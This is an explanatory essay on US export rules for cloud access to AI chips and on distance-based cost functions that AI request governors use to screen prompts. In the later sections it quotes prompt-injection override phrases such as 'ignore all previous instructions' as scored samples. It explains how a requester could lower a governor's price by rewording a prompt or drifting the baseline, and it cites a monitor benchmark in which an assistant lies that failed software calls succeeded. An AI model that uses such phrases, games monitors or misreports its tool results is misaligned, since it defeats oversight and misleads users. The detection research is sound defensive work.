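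A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, including close US allies, but its text does not cover those inside the United States. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips in Virginia, though the newsletter ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

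### From 12 million TPP to 760 chips

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bits per number

The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. On 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, but each number is twice as long, so the result is the same. A customer therefore can't change its total by switching to shorter numbers, although switching does complicate estimates of FLOP.

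To get the total for a group of chips, the supplier adds up their individual scores. The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can thus provide up to 757 H100s to covered companies without triggering the rule. Since these chips usually come in servers of eight, in practice 95 servers, or 760 chips, would trigger it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for newer hardware and finds that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which would fit in four racks, are enough to trigger the rule.

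TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, while training thresholds measure the total computation a developer has used. Renting 760 chips for a day therefore counts the same under TPP as renting them for five years. At 34% of their listed 16-bit speed, the share Heim and colleagues assumed for a frontier training run, 760 H100s would need about 12 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the export threshold is far too low to single out frontier training. ChinaTalk points out that it also catches large inference services.

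### Checking the customer's customers

Suppose a company wants to sell servers to a data centre in Norway. The rule would work roughly like this:

1. The seller asks the data centre for its customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers.
2. The seller works out how much TPP the data centre provides, or will provide, to covered companies.
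3. If the total is above 12 million, the seller applies for a licence.
4. If no licence is necessary, the seller ships the servers and tells the buyer in writing that a later change of use could require one.

If a data centre refuses to answer the seller's questions, or doesn't know the answers, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The seller must also look past the data centre's direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may be needed when a customer from an uncovered country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one.

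This rule resembles the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim proposed, with an extra layer, because the chip seller has to review the data centre's customer checks. But it sorts customers by nationality, regardless of what they are building. A Norwegian company could rent 50,000 chips to build a dangerous model of its own without triggering the rule.

The obligation continues after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents 760 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorisation. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and American-owned operators are not exempt. In effect, BIS is trying to use the law, rather than the hardware, to make a rule stay with the chip after resale.

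A data centre may provide any amount of compute for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the recommendations in a shopping app, if the supplier reports the details to BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption, because it allows operators of recommendation systems to continue for only 90 days before they need a licence.

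### Licences and the 90-day period

Data centres that already provide covered companies with more than 12 million TPP have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't specify exactly which prohibition these licences would lift, which leaves operators unsure what they would be violating without one.

BIS will decide applications case by case. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and hasn't listed the factors it will use to judge them. An applicant therefore can't predict the answer from the size of its request, as a customer can with a published rate limit. Case-by-case review is more lenient than the presumption of denial that usually applies to selling chips directly to China. But since January 2026, BIS has also reviewed sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's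 H200, case by case. For these sales, applicants must show that the sale won't reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

Alongside the new test, BIS announced a broad reading of the 2023 rules, which require a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a covered country. BIS now maintains that this has always included data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. National Law Review treats this reading as a retroactive ban. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules.

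The two tests cover different data centres. If a Chinese company rents 600 of a small data centre's 1,000 H100s, it uses 60% of the capacity but gets only 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. If it rents 800 H100s from a data centre with 100,000, it uses less than 1% of the capacity but gets 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold. Nvidia now requires partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. That would satisfy the older test, but a large data centre could still exceed the new threshold.

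### The end of the country tiers

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers, which Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
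| Allies | The United States and 18 others | Unlimited chips for most buyers |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia and others | Presumption of denial |
| Everyone else | Most of the world | Default allocation of 790 million TPP per country |

The default allocation would have covered about 50,000 H100s, and a country could have received up to twice as much by making security commitments to the US government. Any one buyer could have received 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies could have applied for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, but according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), they would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

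Companies never had to comply with this system because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The repeal also removed the rule's controls on exporting the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models.

A country tier is easy to administer because a shipment's destination is known. But a hospital in Poland and a reseller for a Chinese company would have faced the same restrictions if both were in middle-tier countries. The new rule is based on who will use the chips, which is closer to what worries the US government but much harder to find out.

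BIS still bases some licence requirements on destination. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to prohibited users. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A separate requirement covers shipments to the United Arab Emirates, with exemptions for approved organisations.

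### How much difference the rule could make

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute. These chips tend to sit in larger clusters than those in China, so they make up about a third of the compute that China could use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

They then model how long the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of frontier compute. Every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would add a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The result depends on how much rented compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much leaks through anyway. Suppose the rule covers 95%, BIS approves a fifth of that, and 30% of the remainder leaks. The rule would then stop:

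0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 53%

This would mean a delay of about six months. If BIS approved four-fifths instead, the rule would stop only 13%, and the delay would fall to about a month and a half. The choice of whom to license therefore matters more than the exact threshold. The delay in capability would probably be shorter than the delay in compute, because Chinese developers can learn from other companies' models or steal them.

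The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news aggregator's summary (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The rule did not cause every cancellation, though. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November, before BIS published the rule.

Enforcement should be easier in one respect, because there are few visible data centres. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants. But the recommendation exemption could be a large gap there. The company that runs the two largest sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, a technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this customer is ByteDance. An inspector would have to establish whether a cluster was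 ranking videos or training a model that generates them, and power readings or billing records might not show which.

Intermediaries are another gap, because checking who owns a company on paper won't stop a buyer that lies about its customers. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of the company Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk cites the case as evidence that compute already reaches Chinese companies through apparently innocent buyers.

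BIS can impose heavy penalties when it proves a violation. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal shipments to China. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. Bosch, which reported its own violations, paid BIS half the value of its goods. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that BIS may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

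It is unclear whether the government will use these powers. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government, and the Commerce Department now has to enforce it. ChinaTalk considers enforcement uncertain because, it reports, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board a week after the release to reinstate its chief executive, who had stepped down during a scandal over chip diversion.

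BIS may also lack the legal authority to regulate cloud access. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it this authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but the Senate has not. BIS can reply that it regulates the supply and use of chips, as it has long done, and not the rental service itself. This reply is fairly convincing for new shipments, but weaker for chips that a foreign company bought legally years ago and now uses for a different customer.

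### Adding up divided and modified compute

A company can avoid a compute threshold by dividing its work if the law counts each part separately. The 2023 executive order's threshold for clusters had this weakness because it counted only machines in a single data centre. The November rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources or workloads as if they were one. The link can be digital, so two halves of a cluster in different cities count together.

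The harder case is a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated companies. Neither company provides more than 12 million TPP. If the sites don't share workloads, the rule doesn't appear to add their compute together, and neither company would know about the other rental. The common reporting standards that Heim and colleagues propose would help.

Law firms also differ in how they describe the count within a single data centre. WilmerHale refers to the total access that covered companies receive, while Katten advises operators to track each group of related customers. The difference matters for a data centre that rents 80 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups. Together, the start-ups have 12.7 million TPP, but each has less than a ninth of the threshold.

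A model's training compute depends on which stages are counted. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modifications. The EU's AI Act is similar and includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which closes part of the distillation loophole. In the earlier example, counting the teacher model's compute on the training text raises the 7-billion-parameter model's total from 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^24, above the EU's lower threshold.

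When one company modifies another's model, there is also the question of who is responsible. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. SB 1047 would instead have set a fixed threshold, covering a modified version of a covered model if the changes took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Diffusion Rule's authorisation for foreign data centres allowed fine-tuning that used up to 25% of the original training operations, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

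A percentage limit scales with the size of the model, so it permits more absolute change to the largest models, the ones regulators worry about most. It is also a poor measure of what the change does. A company could remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it and remain far below any of these limits.

### Keeping thresholds up to date

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated for two reasons. Compute gets cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold. Developers also learn to do more with the same amount of compute, so models just below the threshold become more capable. A regulator might raise the threshold in response to cheaper compute, or lower it in response to more efficient development.

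The laws differ in who can set or change the thresholds. The executive order instructed the Commerce Department to define its own technical conditions and revise them regularly, with a threshold of 10^26 operations applying until it did. In Europe, the Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them.

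BIS can act fastest because it can amend its own rules with immediate effect, add countries to its list, or notify a single company that a particular shipment needs a licence. This speed creates uncertainty for companies. Those that built data centres in Malaysia on the understanding that renting to Chinese customers was legal had 90 days to adjust, although some of their contracts run for seven years.

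### Proposals to require permission before training

None of the laws above requires a developer to get a licence before training a large model in its own country, but several proposals would. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024 that sorted AI systems into four tiers, from low to extremely high concern. A new federal agency would have supervised them, and a developer would have needed a permit for systems in the upper tiers. The bill offered a fast exemption for narrow tools such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, much as BIS now exempts recommendation systems.

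*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist and Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, proposes a stricter scheme with tiers based on how far a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems strong in one of these face light rules, while those strong in all three need advance approval and strong evidence of safety. A hard cap above the tiers limits training to 10^27 FLOP and running a model to 10^20 FLOP per second, and only an international agreement could raise it. The running limit is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their listed 16-bit speed, or roughly 130 times the capacity that triggers the November export rule.

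A training threshold can't stop a developer from making up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model runs. Aguirre's design addresses this by capping the speed of a system, but someone has to decide whether 100,000 copies of a model working together are one system or many. The export rule's phrase about linked data centres shows how much such definitions matter.

Requiring permission has a clear advantage over requiring a report when the harm would be irreversible, because the regulator can object before the model exists. It is also much harder for the regulator, who can file a safety plan but has to judge a licence application, often with less expertise than the applicant. A slow agency would delay harmless projects, and one under political pressure could approve dangerous ones. BIS's case-by-case licences, which have no published factors, are exposed to both problems.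 Those licences concern only where chips go, whereas a licence to train would require the regulator to judge what a model might be able to do before anyone had built it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go beyond licensing. The bill, which is not yet law, would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. Casar has since called for prioritising a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Banning traits avoids using compute as a proxy for danger, but inspectors can detect most traits only by testing a finished system.

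## Cost functions that rise with distance from known-safe operation

A legal threshold imposes the same duties on a training run just above the line as on one a hundred times larger. A cost function can treat them differently because it converts a measured quantity into a price, delay or score that rises with it. Davis argues that the cost of a request should grow exponentially with its distance from known-safe operation, however "safe" is defined in a given setting. A designer following this advice has to decide how to measure distance, what form the cost should take and how steeply it should rise. Davis's project mostly concerns the steepness, but the distance measure has far more effect on which requests get through.

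### Turning a request into a distance

Distance is easiest to calculate for a single number. Suppose an employee's requests average 2,000 tokens, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 500. A request for 4,000 tokens is then (4,000 − 2,000)/500 = 4 standard deviations above the baseline. A request for 200 tokens is 3.6 standard deviations below it, even though it uses very little compute. Distance measures how unusual a request is, and an unusual request may be harmless.

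Text takes more work:

1. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. The operator runs a reference set of safe requests through the same model and averages their vectors to get a centre, μ.
3. The governor converts each new request into a vector, *x*, and calculates how far it lies from μ.

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which treats every direction alike. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the safe examples vary in each direction:

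d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely each number in the safe vectors varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose each vector has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. Request A differs from the centre by 4 on the first number, and request B differs by 2 on the second. By Euclidean distance, A is farther away (4 against 2). By Mahalanobis distance, A is 4/4 = 1 away and B is 2/0.5 = 4 away. A governor with a cut-off of 3 would refuse only A if it used Euclidean distance, and only B if it used Mahalanobis distance.

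The choice of distance measure makes a large difference on real text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. It scored each measure by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text lies farther out than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Euclidean distance scored 0.733 and Mahalanobis distance 0.944.

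Davis's governor belongs to a larger project, SCBE-AETHERMOORE, which uses hyperbolic distance. It places every vector inside a ball where distances stretch without limit towards the edge:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)))

A point halfway from the centre to the edge is 1.1 units from the centre, a point 90% of the way is 2.9, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3. Researchers like this geometry for hierarchies because the room grows quickly away from the centre, much as a tree has more branches at each level.

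It may add less here than it seems to. According to SCBE-AETHERMOORE's *AETHERMOORE / SCBE*, the project's mathematical specification, the system first squeezes a vector of length *L* into the ball at radius tanh(α*L*), where α is a constant, and later measures its distance to the nearest of several trusted centres. If there is one trusted centre, in the middle of the ball, and no other transformation intervenes, that distance is:

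2 artanh(tanh(αL)) = 2αL

The squeezing and the stretching cancel out, and what remains is the ordinary length of the vector times a constant.

*SCBE-AETHERMOORE Claims Audit v4* (Davis, 2026) lists the superiority of hyperbolic distance among the project's own disproven claims. On synthetic data, hyperbolic and Euclidean distance from the centre had the same AUC, 0.667, because one always rises when the other does. In a related test with three-point centroids, Euclidean distance did 5% to 23% better.

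### What the requester pays

The cost could be money, a delay, more approvals, or a puzzle that the requester's computer must solve before the server answers. It could also be a number that the governor calculates only to rank requests.

SCBE-AETHERMOORE's documents contain several such cost functions, including one based on approvals. The SCBE-AETHERMOORE technical reference requires one signature for a status update, four for an irreversible action such as deleting data, and six for a system reboot. It assigns each level a "security multiplier", which rises from 1.5 for one signature to 518,400 for six. The first four multipliers follow the formula 1.5^(n²), where *n* is the number of signatures. The same formula gives about 25,000 for five and 2.2 million for six, but the document lists 14,348 and 518,400. The requester's burden rises only from one signature to six. The multiplier doesn't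 measure whether the signers check the request independently, and the protection added by extra signatures depends on this.

*SCBE-AETHERMOORE v3.0.0* (Davis, January 2026) describes another version, in which the computational cost of carrying out an intention rises steeply with the intention's distance from the trusted centre, making hostile actions "geometrically impossible". According to the README (the introductory document) for the downloadable package, a function returns the cost as a number, but the README describes no step that imposes this cost on the sender of a suspicious request. The project charges for runs on its own servers, but the charge is the price of the model usage plus a 2% to 5% fee, regardless of that distance. By February, Davis's audit had reclassified the formula as a cost function for governance instead of a security barrier.

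### The shapes compared

Davis's compute governor uses the formula π^(φ*d*), where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Since any exponential can be rewritten with the base e:

π^(φd) = e^(φ × ln π × d) = e^(1.852d)

The constants π and φ therefore only set the scale. They make the cost rise tenfold for every 1.24 units of distance, and 10^(0.804*d*) gives the same curve. A designer who measured distance in units half as large would need to halve the coefficient 0.804 to keep the same costs.

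The table compares this curve with four others, each with a cost of 1 at the baseline. The last is a barrier, a curve that goes to infinity at a limit, here a distance of 4.

| Distance | Linear, 1 + d | Quadratic, 1 + d² | Exponential, π^(φd) | e^(d²) | Barrier, 1/(1 − d/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
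| 2 | 3 | 5 | 41 | 55 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 259 | 8,100 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 26 | About 10,500 | 72 billion | Not allowed |

Davis's exponential gives the highest cost of the five close to the baseline, where most honest users presumably are. e^(d²) stays lower until a distance of 1.85 and then rises much faster. SCBE-AETHERMOORE's *Complex Systems Analysis Style Guide* (2026) recommends the exponential for monitoring and early warning, and e^(d²) for enforcement. The guide also lists four project formulas and warns against mixing them up.

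All of these curves are designed for ordinary requests that lie near zero, but ordinary text often lies much farther out. If a vector has 1,024 numbers, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance from the centre is √1,024 = 32, with a spread of about 0.7. Ganguly and colleagues found that most of their 10,000 safe texts formed a thin shell like this around an almost empty middle. Under Davis's formula, an ordinary text in that shell would cost more than 10^25 times the base price without an adjustment. The operator has to subtract the typical distance, or rescale the distances, before applying any of the curves.

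### A base below one

The project's other main formula is R^(d²), which rises with distance only if R is greater than 1. If R is 0.5, the cost falls as a request gets farther from safety, from 1 at a distance of zero to 0.5 at 1, 0.06 at 2 and 0.002 at 3. If R is exactly 1, every request has the same cost.

This point matters because Davis's January report defines R as the request's radial distance from the trusted centre, rather than as a constant, and *d* as the number of verification layers. Every point in the hyperbolic ball has an ordinary radius below 1. If R is that radius, a request 90% of the way to the edge, checked by 14 layers, would cost 0.9^(14²), or about a billionth. Adding layers would lower the cost further.

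Other SCBE-AETHERMOORE documents avoid the problem by making R a fixed base, typically e or 1.5, and *d* the distance. The sample code in SCBE-AETHERMOORE's *Harmonic Scaling & Hyperbolic Geometry Bug Fixes* (2026) rejects any R of 1 or less. The document also discusses tests that failed because the cost grew too slowly at distances below 1. It correctly concludes that the formula was right and the tests' expected values were too high, since at a distance of 0.5 the cost is e^(0.5²), or only 1.28.

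### Why a cut-off makes the shape irrelevant

Suppose a governor allows a request if its cost, f(d), is no higher than a limit *c*. If f always rises with distance, it has an inverse, and:

f(d) ≤ c exactly when d ≤ f⁻¹(c)

The governor could therefore skip the cost function and compare the distance with a fixed number. To refuse everything beyond a distance of 2, an operator could set the limit at 3 for the linear curve in the table, 5 for the quadratic, 41 for Davis's exponential, 55 for e^(d²) or 2 for the barrier. Each would allow and refuse the same requests. An attacker at a distance of 3 is refused whether the calculated cost is 4 or 8,100. The curves are also interchangeable in a system with several tiers, because the operator can convert each boundary separately. Hyperbolic and Euclidean distance tied in Davis's audit for the same reason, since the AUC depends only on the order in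 which a measure ranks requests.

The argument assumes that the governor has boiled the request down to a single distance before applying the curve. The shape can change decisions if the governor applies the curve to several measurements and adds up the results. SCBE-AETHERMOORE's *Langues Weighting System (LWS)* (2026) does this with six dimensions:

L = Σ w × e^(β(d + sin(ωt + φ)))

In this formula, *w* is the weight of a dimension, β sets the steepness, φ is a starting angle instead of the golden ratio, and the sine term makes the cost rise and fall over time. With equal weights of 1, β at 1 and no sine term, a request that deviates by 3 in one of the six dimensions and not at all in the others costs e³ + 5, or about 25. A request that deviates by 0.5 in every dimension costs 6 × e^0.5, or about 10. A linear sum would give both requests the same cost, because each deviates by 3 in total.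 A designer might well want the exponential sum if one extreme reading is more worrying than six slightly odd ones.

The sine term is harder to justify as part of a price. With β at 1, it can make the same request cost up to 7.4 times as much at one moment as at another, so a patient attacker could wait until the price is low.

### The score behind Davis's decisions

The steep formulas don't decide which requests SCBE-AETHERMOORE blocks. According to the README, decisions use a bounded score:

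score = 1/(1 + d + 2p)

A score of 1 is safest, and the score approaches zero as *d* or *p* grows. Davis calls *p* the phase deviation. The system assigns six semantic axes angles spaced 60 degrees apart, and *p* apparently measures how far a request is from the angle it should have. SCBE-AETHERMOORE's *Language Guardrails*, a guide to describing the project, also gives this scoring formula as the production formula in place of R^(d²).

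The README works through the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", a common opening for a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. It reports *d* = 2.5 and *p* = 0.8:

1/(1 + 2.5 + 1.6) = 1/5.1 ≈ 0.196

This is just below 0.20, so the system denies the request. The reciprocal makes no difference to the outcome, because every boundary on the score corresponds to a boundary on *d* + 2*p*:

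| Decision | Score | Equivalent range of d + 2p |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.75 or more | Up to 0.33 |
| Quarantine | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.33 to 1.22 |
| Escalate | 0.20 to 0.45 | 1.22 to 4 |
| Deny | Below 0.20 | Above 4 |

The phrase comes to 4.1. SCBE-AETHERMOORE's *Hyperbolic Geometry AI Safety Framework with 14-Layer Architecture* describes an earlier release that gave the phrase the same *p* but a distance of zero. The phrase scored 0.385 in that release, and all of the suspicion came from *p*. The project's JavaScript package still returns that score and escalates the request. The README attributes the difference to an "intent screen" that only the Python package has, which suggests that the distance of 2.5 comes from matching known attack phrases rather than from geometry.

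The README's other examples show that a higher calculated cost does not always lead to a stricter decision. After an upgrade, the system quarantined "Ignore all instructions", which had a cost of 16.20, but allowed "Bypass safety filter", which had a cost of 21.54. The second prompt's cost was 1.20 before the upgrade, so the 18-fold increase made no difference to the person sending it.

### When someone pays the price

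The steepness of the curve matters when requesters pay the cost and can choose what to request. Suppose each employee gets 100 credits a day and a baseline request costs one credit. Under Davis's exponential, an employee could make 15 requests at a distance of 1 or two at a distance of 2, but couldn't afford any at a distance of 3. Under the linear curve, the employee could make 50 requests at a distance of 1 or 25 at a distance of 3. An employee who can do the job with a more ordinary request therefore has much more reason to do so under the exponential. Whether that justifies making real prices steep is an economic question.

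A steep curve also magnifies errors in the distance. If the governor overestimates *d* by 0.5, Davis's formula multiplies the price by e^(1.852 × 0.5), or 2.5, at any distance. If the governor overestimates half of all distances by 0.5 and underestimates the other half by 0.5, the distance errors cancel out, but people still pay 46% too much on average. With the curve e^(d²), the error in price grows with distance from the baseline. Measuring a distance of 3 as 3.5 multiplies the price by 26, while under the linear curve it adds only 12.5%.

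An error of 0.5 is not large for this project. Two versions of its software give distances for "ignore all previous instructions" that differ by 2.5, which would change the prompt's price about a hundredfold.

A requester can also try to lower the price by changing the measured distance without changing what they ask for. Under the exponential, rewording a harmful prompt so that it appears half a unit closer to the baseline cuts its price by 60%. If the baseline follows recent use, as in Anthropic's limits on sudden growth, the requester can also move it gradually. One jump of 5 units would cost about 10,500 times the base price, but ten steps of half a unit would cost 25 times the base price in total. The operator can prevent this drift by measuring from a fixed reference set, but people would then pay more whenever their legitimate work changes.

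### How well distance finds harmful requests

Davis's project has published several tests of its detector. The most informative used 56 reworded prompt injections and 32 "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The default screen blocked 50% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of the harmless prompts. With an optional classifier from the company ProtectAI, the system caught 93% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless prompts. The README attributes the improvement to the classifier, not the geometry.

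Flagging 28% of all prompts at random would catch about 28% of the attacks, so the default does better than chance, but not by enough to rely on alone. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary prompts. The estimate comes from only 32 harmless prompts, so the true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 45%.

Geometry did better in another test, which Davis (2026) reported in a March post. The test used 200 attacks that were new to a trained classifier. The classifier had scored 95.8% on its usual evaluation set but caught only 34.5% of these attacks, while a geometric gate caught 49%. Combining both with a third detector raised the figure to 54.5%, so the detectors caught somewhat different attacks, which is a good reason to combine them. But Davis wrote the attack generator, and some of its categories follow the project's own concepts. The system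 caught every example of "spin drift", one such category, but only 10% of polite requests for a model's hidden instructions. The post gives no false-alarm rate for this test, so the gate could have caught more attacks simply because it flags more inputs of every kind.

Ganguly and colleagues built a stronger detector on the same idea, training it on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three embedding models convert each new text into vectors, and the detector checks where the text lies relative to its nearest neighbours in the safe set. It caught 95% of one collection of offensive posts while wrongly flagging 2% of safe prompts. At the same catch rate, the best rival wrongly flagged 75.2% of safe prompts.

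Those results may overstate how well the method works. The safe prompts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants, while the offensive texts came from a separate dataset of tweets, so a detector could do well by telling tweets from instructions without recognising offence. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer unnecessary refusals on a test designed to measure them, which is some evidence that their method does more than recognise the source.

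Hyperbolic distance can work well when the embedding model has learned to use it. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia et al., 2026) describes a detector that screens prompts for image generation and image search. The detector has a fixed centre and learns only the smallest radius that contains most of a set of harmless prompts, then blocks any prompt outside it. The paper reports that it beat five other detectors across six datasets and held up against attacks designed to disguise harmful prompts. The detector uses a plain cut-off, with no cost curve. Much of its performance probably comes from the embedding model, whose developers had already trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe images and captions.

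Failures that nobody anticipated are harder to detect. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests its own safety classifiers on seven kinds of misbehaviour that had been removed from their training data, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed software calls. In the training data, for instance, software calls always worked and were always safe. When a call failed and the assistant claimed that it had succeeded, the classifier missed the lie, but a distance detector flagged the conversation because the error was unfamiliar.

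On average, the classifiers caught 39% of the failures. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, raised this to 45%. That is a bigger gain than Feng and colleagues got from a classifier 20 times larger, so distance is worth adding, though the combination still misses more than half of the failures.

Feng and colleagues also included 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, because the detector could flag a request as unsafe only because its language is unfamiliar. Once developers notice such cases, they can fix them by adding them to the reference set. Until then, if the governor sends distant requests to a reviewer, Swahili speakers have to wait. If it charges by Davis's formula, and the language adds one unit of distance, a Swahili speaker pays 6.4 times as much as an English speaker for the same question.

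Familiar requests can also be harmful. The detector in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe prompt, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar only if it is far from both. A standard request for bomb-making instructions would be close to the unsafe average, so a governor that set costs by distance from the nearer average would charge little for it. An ordinary classifier would have to catch the request.

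Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further, arguing that distance doesn't reliably show even how unfamiliar an input is. A model learns features that help with its training task, and an input can be completely new in ways those features don't capture. They find that larger models and more data don't remove these errors. For a compute governor, this is a better argument against setting prices automatically than against using distance at all, because an unreliable warning can still be useful to a reviewer who reads the request.

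### Barriers around a known safe set

Control engineers also use functions that react more strongly as a system approaches danger, but they define the safe set first. A control barrier function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller may choose any action that satisfies:

dh/dt ≥ −k × h

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes, and *k* is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If it starts at h₀, then after time *t* it is at least h₀ × e^(−kt), which never reaches zero.

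Suppose a chip must not exceed 85 °C. Its margin is 85 minus its temperature, and the governor limits how fast it may warm to *k* times that margin. If the operator sets *k* to 0.1 per minute, the chip may warm by up to 2 degrees a minute at 65 °C and half a degree a minute at 80 °C. At 85 °C it may not warm at all, no matter how much anyone pays. If a new job would break the warming limit, the governor can run it at lower power, changing the operator's plans as little as possible.

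Optimisation software uses a related method, a penalty that rises to infinity at the edge of the permitted region. The software stays inside the region because it calculates the penalty for every option and picks the option with the lowest total. A penalty that an attacker never incurs does not keep the attacker inside.

A barrier of this kind requires a defined limit, a sensor that measures the distance to it, and a reasonable prediction of how each action will change that distance. Temperature, power and token budgets meet all three conditions, so barriers are a good fit for the part of a compute governor that manages resources. Misuse meets none of them very well. Nobody can define the exact boundary between safe and unsafe requests, and unlike a chip, which takes time to heat up, a conversation can cross that boundary in one sentence.

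SCBE-AETHERMOORE's hyperbolic ball looks like a barrier, because Davis's exponential does go to infinity at the edge. For a point at radius *r*, measured from the centre of the ball, the cost is:

((1 + r)/(1 − r))^1.852

At half the radius this is about 7.7, and at 99% it is about 18,000. But the project's specification maps every vector of finite length to a point inside the edge, so no request can reach the edge, and even the most dangerous request has a finite cost. The edge corresponds to infinitely long vectors, and no operator has chosen it as the limit of what is safe.

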